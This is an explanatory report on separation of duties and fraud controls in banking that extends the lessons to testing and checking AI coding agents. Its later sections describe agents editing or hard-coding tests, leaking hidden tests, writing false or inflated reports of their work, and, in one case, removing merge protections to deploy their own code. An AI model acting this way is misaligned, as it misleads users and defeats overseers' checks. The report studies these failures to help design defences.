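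This is good evidence that a second approver with different incentives can improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about fraud, since honest borrowers default too. It also applies only to loans near one bank's cut-off, and the method assumes that loan officers can't move applications to the side of the cut-off they prefer. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that some officers re-entered an applicant's details until the loan passed, and that loans with extra attempts defaulted more often.

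Paying people for the loans they approve seems to do harm. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Bendavid studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers based on how much they lent. These officers made 31% more new loans, their average loan grew by 15%, and their default rate rose by 24%.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The survey produced 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories.

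Examiners attributed 33% of the cases mainly to missing controls, 19% to someone overriding existing controls and 18% to a lack of management review. The shares in ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2020) were nearly the same, at 32%, 18% and 18%.

Losses rose steeply with the number of people involved:

| Offenders | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
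| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that people who work together can get past more controls. But a large scheme may also need more people. If separated duties stop most people from stealing alone, the frauds that remain will mostly involve collusion. An organisation with good controls could therefore have fewer frauds but a higher median loss.

The survey can show only associations. It includes no organisations without fraud for comparison, and an examiner who already knows how the money was taken can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it. ACFE also compares losses with and without each of 18 controls, but segregation of duties isn't one of them. The median loss was 50% lower in organisations with surprise audits ($74,000 against $149,000), and it was also 50% lower in those with a code of conduct. A code of conduct is very unlikely to halve losses by itself.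 Organisations that have one are probably better run in other ways, and the same may be true of those that hold surprise audits.

### Weak controls and later fraud

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, reduced hindsight bias by starting from warnings issued before the fraud became public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires auditors of larger US public companies to report any "material weakness", a flaw in controls serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go undetected.

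In a 2015 working version of their paper, Donelson and colleagues examined 14,093 yearly audit reports from 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 disclosed a material weakness. They used government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits to identify 127 frauds that came to light in the next three years. They then paired 1,406 of the reports that disclosed a weakness with reports on similar companies that had none. Fraud came to light at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of the others.

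A published weakness might attract investigators without making fraud more likely, so the researchers excluded the three frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the weakness. The result held. Companies with weaknesses also scored worse on a measure of suspicious accounts that didn't depend on anyone having discovered a fraud.

Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accountants or problems with senior managers' conduct, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process did not. The study didn't class poor segregation of duties as company-wide, so a report that mentioned only that problem would have fallen into the second group. That group included many other kinds of weakness, so the result may not hold for segregation of duties alone. The study also provides little evidence about traders, because more than 90% of the frauds involved the chief executive or chief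 financial officer.

Auditors also miss weaknesses. Only 36 of the 127 frauds followed a reported weakness, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017). *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka) found that auditors often fail to identify which controls they need to evaluate. Some companies classed as sound therefore probably had weak controls, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

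### What separation costs

Suppose a firm pays $80,000 a year for a clerk to check entries. If it has a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million fraud and the clerk halves that chance, the expected saving is $25,000 a year, much less than the clerk's salary. With the same probabilities, the expected saving for a trading desk that could lose $500 million is $2.5 million a year.

Counting honest mistakes as well as fraud can change whether the smaller firm should hire the clerk. If staff make 20,000 entries a year and the clerk cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the firm avoids 180 errors a year. At $400 each, that saves $72,000, which makes the clerk worth hiring. But average losses are a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the business, as happened at Barings.

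Delay is harder to measure in money. A payment that needs two approvals can't go out until the slower approver signs, and staff who can't wait get round the rule, for example by sharing passwords. Splitting a job also leaves fewer people who understand all of it, which makes a false explanation harder to recognise. A compensating control may cost less than full separation, but it still takes staff time.

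### Sagan's case against adding people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US to post more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less safe, for three reasons.

One is that each addition brings a new way for everything to fail at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his illustration, an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing, far higher than in reality, and the plane can fly on one. The chance of a crash with *n* engines is:

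1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

That gives 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. In an office, everyone who can alter a payment is another possible thief. A checker who can block a payment but cannot create or change one adds much less risk.

People also make less effort when they know somebody else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. If a clerk working alone catches 90% of false entries, and two clerks who rely on each other catch 65% each, the pair catches about 88%, so the employer pays a second salary and catches slightly fewer false entries.

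Finally, people may take more risk because they feel protected. Sagan argues that this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that the booster joint had a second rubber seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. A bank that raises a trader's limits because its controls are good may be making the same mistake.

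Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. Sagan's model of shirking started with one guard who was 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn showed that the result depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, overall protection no longer collapses. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that their failures are otherwise unrelated.

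| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn added that a larger guard force has enough people for a rule that nobody does a critical task alone, while a small one does not. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the pitfalls had been overstated, citing the service record of airliners' engines. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Infiltrators among the guards made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a decline. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan held supervisory capacity constant while the force grew, so the result is partly a warning against hiring guards faster than managers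 can supervise them.

Sagan's argument applies most strongly to a second person who repeats the first one's check. Separating duties mainly gives people different powers, and a settlements clerk who is the only person able to release payments can't assume that a colleague will do it. But where several departments review the same trade, as they did at Société Générale, each can still leave the checking to the others.

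### Planting a false entry

Bunn's answer to the lack of data was to use the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already staged with laser-tag-style weapons. A bank can run a similar test by planting test items in its records. A senior manager outside trading authorises the test, and the reviewer keeps a sealed list of the planted items so that staff can remove them before they affect payments or published accounts.

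| Planted item | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A trade that the exchange has no record of | The daily comparison shows a break |
| A forged confirmation with a false telephone number | The back office calls the number on its own list |
| A broker's quote with one figure altered | The valuation team gets the original from the broker |
| An attempt to release a payment from a trader's login | The software refuses |

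The test should continue after someone notices the item, because noticing was not enough to stop Kerviel. The reviewer can have a trader offer a plausible excuse, then record whether the clerk asks for outside evidence and how long the item stays open.

Catching a few planted entries is weak evidence that a check works. If staff catch 20 out of 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such entries, at 95% confidence. If they catch 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Planted entries can also show whether two checkers have the same blind spots. If each misses 10 out of 100 and six of those are the same entries, the correlation between their misses is about 0.56. The second checker then catches only four of the ten entries the first one missed, while an independent checker with the same miss rate would catch about nine.

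Guards in a mock attack know that it is a test, and Bunn noted that this may hide shirking. He also wanted people independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards would be reluctant to consider that they might shirk. A bank that plants false entries as a test can avoid the first problem by not announcing the date. The bigger difficulty is that a reviewer will plant entries that seem suspicious to him, rather than the ones a fraudster would know will pass. Someone who has worked on the desk will plant better ones, such as a false sale with a clearing date that moves back every evening.

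## Testing AI-written code with tests its author did not write and cannot change

A bank that plants a false entry in its records knows in advance what its staff should find. Similarly, a software tester runs a program on an input for which the right answer is known and checks whether the output matches. To test a program that calculates variation margin, a programmer could enter the 100 index futures from the earlier example, a price that falls from 5,000 to 4,970 and a value of $50 a point. The program should report that the bank owes $150,000.

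A test is only as good as its expected answer, so it matters who supplied that answer and who can change it. AI systems that write code can often both supply the answer and change it.

### How a coding agent can check itself

A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer. A user describes a task, and the model reads the files it needs, edits the code and runs the tests. It reads the test output before choosing its next action, and continues this way until it decides it has finished or runs out of time. A separate program, the grader, may then run a final set of tests and record a score.

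The agent may have up to four powers over the tests, each with a parallel in the trading frauds:

| Power | What can go wrong | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | The tests repeat the agent's own mistake | Rusnak's computer supplied the exchange rates used to value his trades |
| Seeing the tests | The code works only on the tested cases | Klein learned the $50,000 limit and stayed under it |
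| Editing the tests | A failing test disappears or becomes easier | Macquarie's traders could amend their own records |
| Reaching the grader | The score no longer depends on the code | Leeson signed off the reconciliation with the exchange |

An agent that can run code is harder to confine than one that only answers questions. NIST warns that running code gives an agent many new, unintended ways to complete an evaluation task.

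These powers lead to two different failures. The first is that the same misunderstanding ends up in both the code and the test. Suppose the agent assumes that a fall in price always costs the bank money. That is true if the bank has bought futures, but a bank that has sold them gains. The agent writes this mistake into the code, then writes a test that checks that a bank with 100 sold contracts owes $150,000 after a price fall. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. These are correlated errors, like those of two clerks who learned the same wrong rule.

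The other failure is gaming the test. When its code fails a correct test, the agent changes the test or writes code that handles only the tested case. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Researchers often call it cheating, but they observe what the agent did, not what it intended. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

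A test writer who has never seen the code can help catch a misunderstanding that the code's author would otherwise repeat in the tests. Preventing gaming requires blocking the agent from editing the tests, because an agent with edit access can change even good tests so that its code passes.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model's tests catch faults in its own code. They used two small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The programming tasks came from three public collections: HumanEval+, with 164 problems; MBPP, with 974 mostly basic ones; and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 harder ones that often need outside software libraries.

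Each model wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers ran the collections' own tests on them and kept only programs that gave wrong answers. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests, since such faults are easy to find. For each task, they kept the remaining program with the least obvious fault.

The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had produced the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

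Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models did better with a new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

A model that sees both the code and the description seems to make little use of the description. When a model saw both in a new conversation, its tests caught 13 percentage points fewer faults on average than when it saw only the description. Tests written from the code alone did only about two points worse than tests written from both. Similarly, staff at Société Générale stopped looking for other evidence once they had Kerviel's explanation.

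Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompts meant to make the models think harder. These asked the model to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to question its first draft of the tests. With the code in view, the resulting tests still caught 13 to 16 points fewer faults than those from the plain request based on the description.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that tests written after the code often ran the faulty code but recorded the wrong output as the expected one. The researchers also suggest this, though they did not measure the quality of the expected answers directly. The number of tests does not explain the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its drafts and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set caught more faults. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, does not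 explain it either, because it was above 95% for every model under both of the main arrangements.

Using a new conversation is an easy improvement, but the models still missed three faults in four. The researchers chose hard faults, which lowers both figures, and none of the five models was its maker's strongest. A new conversation makes errors less correlated but not independent, because both conversations use the same model and any misunderstandings it learned in training can affect both.

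### Do an agent's own tests help it?

An agent might do better work by testing as it goes, even if its tests are poor evidence for anyone else. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed the original project's tests.

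How often a model wrote tests had little relation to how many problems it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

The researchers then changed the instructions, asking two models to write tests and two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
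|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Resource use changed more. Without test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Many of the "tests" did not check anything. In the five models that wrote enough of them to study, commands that displayed a value outnumbered those that compared one with an expected answer. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 displays and five comparisons on the problems it solved. An agent that prints a value to see what its code is doing is like a trader who looks at his position during the day, which can be useful but is not a reconciliation.

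The result does not prove that self-written tests are useless. Chen and colleagues ran each instruction only once per problem, and Kimi K2 Thinking's true change could be between a loss of 6.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.2. The agents could also still run the projects' existing human-written tests. A firm can reasonably let an agent write any number of tests while it works, as long as nobody counts them when deciding whether to accept the code.

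### Where the expected answers come from

A test writer who doesn't see the code still needs a source for the expected answers. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) of TD Bank in Toronto compared a short work request with a full specification, which is a written list of rules for what the program must do.

In their main experiment, models wrote 48 small programs from short requests that left out some rules. Thirty of the programs had faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written half of the programs, then wrote tests for all of them, without copying its expected answers from the code. The researchers varied what they gave it:

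| What the test writer received | Faults caught out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with a reminder to test unusual and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list, with one test for each rule | 30 |

A model then tried to repair the code using the failed tests. In a version with three sizes of Claude model, all the programs were correct when the test writer had used the specification, compared with 62% when it had used the request and the reminder.

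Tests based on the specification also raised no false alarms on three trickier tasks, while tests based on the request and reminder wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks. One task was to turn a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. The test writer tried zero and assumed that the program should report an error, although no rule required one. An agent that changes its code to pass such a test makes correct code worse.

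Part of this gain was almost guaranteed by the experiment's design. The model that wrote the code never saw the missing rules, so a test writer who had them was bound to find more of the omissions. Haeri and Ghelichi show that tests also miss faults when their writer lacks the rules. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, the tests caught only six of 30 faults. On eight tasks where the rules were clear and the difficulty lay in the algorithm, they found no faults in 45 valid programs, so there were none for better tests to catch.

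The specification is outside evidence, much as the exchange's record is for a bank. Tests based on the specification won't check a rule it leaves out, and they aren't independent of the agent if the agent wrote the specification.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming by changing the tests in existing collections of coding tasks to contradict the instructions. In the margin example, the instructions would still imply a debt of $150,000, but the altered test would require $151,000. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. An honest agent therefore fails, and any pass shows that the agent broke the instructions.

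OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on large software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognised a tested case and treated it specially.

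The researchers then restricted access to the tests in the large projects. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, unaltered tasks. Their performance on those tasks recovered when they could read the tests but not change them. Read-only access stopped cheating by editing the tests, which made it particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code to fit the tests.

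The near-zero figure for hidden tests shows that agents could not cheat this way, but it is little evidence of whether they were inclined to. An agent that cannot see a test cannot know that the test wrongly requires $151,000. *ImpossibleBench* reports that in the few cases where agents passed anyway, most seemed to have written code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests.

Stricter instructions also greatly reduced cheating in some settings. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the large projects, a similar change reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a formal way to stop and ask for a person then cut GPT-5's rate on those projects from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect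 on Claude Opus 4.1.

When agents could see which tests had failed and try again, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the impossible tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat at work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this distinction and instead tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. An impossible task is more like the order Klein was given to cut his risk within days, which he thought he could not carry out honestly. The agents were also explicitly told not to fix the tests, but some of their edits would be welcome in other circumstances, since a programmer who finds a wrong test should normally fix it.

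### When hidden tests add something new

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied tasks with an honest solution. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so an agent that has built the program properly should pass both sets. The researchers measured the difference:

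gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One agent built a database that passed every visible test because it handled each type of query correctly in isolation. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined several types in one query.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores could not separate good programs from bad ones. The gaps tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

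Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but most of it did not come from deliberate cheating. The usual problem was that a program's parts did not work together, as in the database. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but not of dishonesty.

Choosing between programs by their visible test scores can make matters worse. In one deliberate case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The procedure kept several versions and favoured whichever passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The procedure chose another version that only stored the right outputs for the visible tests, and so passed 97% of those and 0% of the hidden ones. A manager who picks the best of several AI-written programs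 by their visible scores could make the same choice, even if no agent had changed a test.

Showing the agent more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added combined features to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, rated hidden tests less highly. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems with test files that the agents could edit, but held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. AI judges also read the finished code, and people reviewed every case that the hidden tests or the judges flagged.

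The hidden tests gave false alarms on some honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. They also missed three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the puzzle in general. On puzzles with clear rules, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating or shortcuts, so the hidden tests added little to it. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases, and Gabor and colleagues expect larger programs to be harder for such judges to assess.

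The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their hidden tests were different. *EvilGenie* drew its hidden tests at random from the same pool as its visible ones, so both sets missed any situation the pool did not cover. *SpecBench* used hidden tests written to check something the visible tests did not. A second set of tests is most useful when it covers what the first set misses.

Gabor and colleagues also found that poor tests encourage cheating. Nine puzzles had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the puzzle's own rules. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its code on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 clear puzzles. Nine puzzles are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference is large.

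### Do abler models cheat more?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure the length of software tasks that a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Some of the model's submissions exposed information about hidden tests. Hiding a test is therefore not enough if the agent's code can still reach it.

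The cheating made the measurement almost useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

METR had also studied unreleased models for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal systems, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding from that work that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one test collection.

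Rogero finds that studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often:

| Source | Finding | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Abler models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one | Passes on impossible tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weaker models had larger gaps | Difference between visible and hidden scores |
| Gabor and colleagues | No clear trend over time, with a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models | Cheating on a fixed set of puzzles |
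| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model | Cheating on software tasks |

Much of this disagreement may come from what each study measured. Suppose agents cheat only when stuck. A weaker model gets stuck on 60% of tasks and cheats on 20% of those, so it cheats on 12% of all tasks. A stronger model gets stuck on only 10% but cheats on 60% of those, or 6% of all tasks. The stronger model therefore cheats half as often on ordinary tasks but three times as often on impossible ones, where both models are always stuck.

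The example also shows why a falling cheating rate on an old set of puzzles may not be reassuring. Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. The *SpecBench* result also calls for caution, because a weaker model can have a large gap just by being worse at combining features.

Hidden tests also don't detect whether an agent copied a known fix, a problem that grows with the agent's access to the internet. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, conducted by the coding-tool company Cursor. An AI auditor classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix rather than worked out. Copying hardly matters to a user who only wants working code, but it invalidates a measurement of what the model can do by itself.

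### An order of work for a small task

Suppose a bank wants a short program that calculates its daily variation margin on index futures. One employee can be in charge of the rules and tests while a coding agent writes the program.

1. Before anyone writes code, the member of staff lists the rules and works out one example of each by hand:

| Rule | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer pays when the price falls | 100 contracts bought, price falls from 5,000 to 4,970 | Pay $150,000 |
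| A seller receives money when the price falls | 100 contracts sold, same prices | Receive $150,000 |
| No money moves if the price is unchanged | 100 contracts bought, price stays at 5,000 | $0 |
| A missing price stops the calculation | 100 contracts bought, no new price | An error that names the contract |

2. A second person, or an AI model in a new conversation, writes at least one test for each rule without seeing any code. The member of staff checks the expected answers against the examples.

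3. The member of staff adds hidden tests that combine the rules. If the bank has bought 100 contracts through one desk and sold 40 through another, the same fall in price should cost it 60 × 30 × $50, or $90,000. Old statements from the clearing member are even better, because they give the true margin on real positions and neither the agent nor its user made them up.

4. Somebody tries the tests on a deliberately broken program, such as one that treats sales as purchases. If the tests pass, they are too weak. This is the software equivalent of planting a false entry.

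5. The hidden tests and the grader go on a separate computer or account that the agent cannot read or change. The agent's code should not run with access to them either. The agent gets a read-only copy of the visible tests, and the grader uses its own copy.

6. The agent receives the full list of rules and an instruction to stop and report any test that contradicts them. It may write its own tests while it works, but they do not count towards acceptance.

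7. The grader runs both sets on the finished code. If the program passes all 12 visible tests and only five of eight hidden ones, the gap is 37.5 percentage points. The member of staff looks at the three failures before deciding whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a special case written for the tests or a mistake in the tests themselves.

8. If the code needs more work, the member of staff tells the agent which rule it broke without showing it the hidden test. Each round of feedback still reveals something, so the final check should include a few tests that have played no part in earlier rounds.

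For a script that one person will use once, most of these steps would take longer than the programming. The rules, a few hand-worked examples and a read-only copy of the tests take only minutes to prepare, and they stop the agent from setting or changing the expected answers. A program that will release payments also justifies the separate grader, and a person should read the program's code before it goes live.

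## Checking an AI agent's report against the record of its work

A coding agent that has finished a program usually writes a short report of what it changed, which tests it ran and whether everything works. Like Klein's daily profit estimates at Macquarie, the report is quick to read and often right, but it comes from the party being checked. The obvious record to compare it with is the transcript, which contains the agent's messages, actions and tool outputs in order.

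### Checking one report claim by claim

The checker splits the report into statements that a record could confirm or contradict. For each one, the checker decides what action or output the transcript should contain if the statement is true, then looks for it.

Suppose an agent edited the margin program, ran the 12 visible tests, edited the program again and tried to upload it to the bank's shared code store. Its report makes four claims:

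| Claim | What the transcript contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I added an error for missing prices" | The second edit adds it | Supported |
| "All 12 tests pass" | Twelve passes, all before the second edit | Unsupported |
| "I compared the results with last month's statements" | No command that opens a statement | Unsupported |
| "The program is in the shared store" | An upload that ended in an error | Contradicted |

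The claim about the tests may still be true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond it, and warns that missing support doesn't prove a claim false. The claim about the statements is more doubtful. A complete transcript contains everything the agent did, so if no command opened a statement, the comparison almost certainly never happened. If the transcript may be incomplete, the checker should leave the claim unresolved.

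*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim that its work is verified only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the code. When the study gave agents a reminder, unsupported claims of verification at first fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs. But over the complete runs, including work that agents later resumed, they rose from 22 to 32. Chance could explain that rise, but the reminder didn't solve the problem.

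A report can pass all these checks and still leave something out, so the checker also needs the user's original request. The checker should look in the record for an action that addresses each part of that request. A back-office clerk has the same reason to ask another bank for every outstanding trade, not just those in their own bank's books.

### Fabrication, overconfidence and honest mistakes

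An agent can make a false or unsupported claim in several ways, and they call for different responses:

| Kind | What the record contains | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing the claim could have come from | The agent reports a comparison with statements it never opened | Distrust the whole report |
| Overconfidence | A real result that establishes less than the claim | The tests passed on an earlier version of the program | Run the missing check |
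| Honest mistake | A result that reasonably suggested the claim | The upload tool printed "done" after sending the file to the wrong place | Correct the claim and fix the tool |

These labels describe the evidence the agent had, which is easier to establish than its intent. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested AI monitors in a setting where both gaming and honest failure could produce a score higher than the agent's real progress justified. Small monitors could not tell the two apart. A more capable monitor met the standard set in advance, but when an agent used a trick that had not been described to the monitor, the monitor usually described the action correctly without classifying it as manipulation. A checker should therefore record what the agent did before classifying it.

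Overconfidence seems to be the most common kind of inaccurate report. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The claims came from problems that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) had classed as inaccurate self-reporting. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent tested a plugin against a simulated version of the surrounding software, where it started in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the healthy result came from the previous version. The sample leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, so the proportion may differ among false claims as a whole.

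### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports from a random sample of sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

A systematic method helps to find such claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of the unfaithful claims when the researchers gave it instructions based on the kinds of error they had already found. About 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It caught 60% when they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

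Some claims need very little judgement to check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and then used the transcripts to see which files they had opened. The test was lenient, because a file counted as opened if one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

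The agent claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in the remaining 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

Checking only for explicit false claims can make the more misleading model look more honest. Among incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 10% and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. Grok omitted the gap from its report in another 66%, whereas Opus always either disclosed it or made the false claim. Counting both false claims and omissions, Grok misled the user in 76% of its incomplete runs and Opus in 59%.

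A checker with little time should start with claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, all nine unsupported reports on that work claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Transluce's search for severe cases

In August 2026 the AI research organisation Transluce published a study of 8,600 real sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and Transluce's internal use. The study found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severely weakened a review of their own work in 1.9%.

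These figures are compatible with the much higher rate found by Yang and colleagues, who counted any unfaithful claim, however minor. Transluce's figures cover only severe cases.

Transluce's rubric for overselling is a version of the claim-by-claim check. An AI judge lists the agent's claims about its work and searches the transcript for evidence. It then checks whether the evidence contradicts each claim, or whether the agent claimed to have verified something it never observed. The judge excludes gaps that the agent disclosed, estimates labelled as estimates, and claims that would not mislead a reasonable user, but it still counts a misleading claim that the agent later corrected.

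A case counts as severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or if it was flagrant. Inventing a test result is flagrant, as is reporting success when the agent's reasoning shows it had concluded that the task did not succeed. Misreading a log is not flagrant, because the agent had some basis for its claim.

The judge counts a review as weakened if a check applied to the work and an action reduced that check, unless the user knowingly approved the bypass. In one severe case, a project required a reviewer's approval and a passing automated check before anyone could merge code into its main version. The agent removed both requirements, merged its own work and then restored them. The merge also deployed the code automatically.

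Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge. The researchers refined the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then re-examined the cases marked severe. Before deciding whether to overturn a verdict, it wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour had not occurred. This check can remove false alarms but cannot find cases the judge missed. Transluce also found omissions hard to detect, so its rates may be too low.

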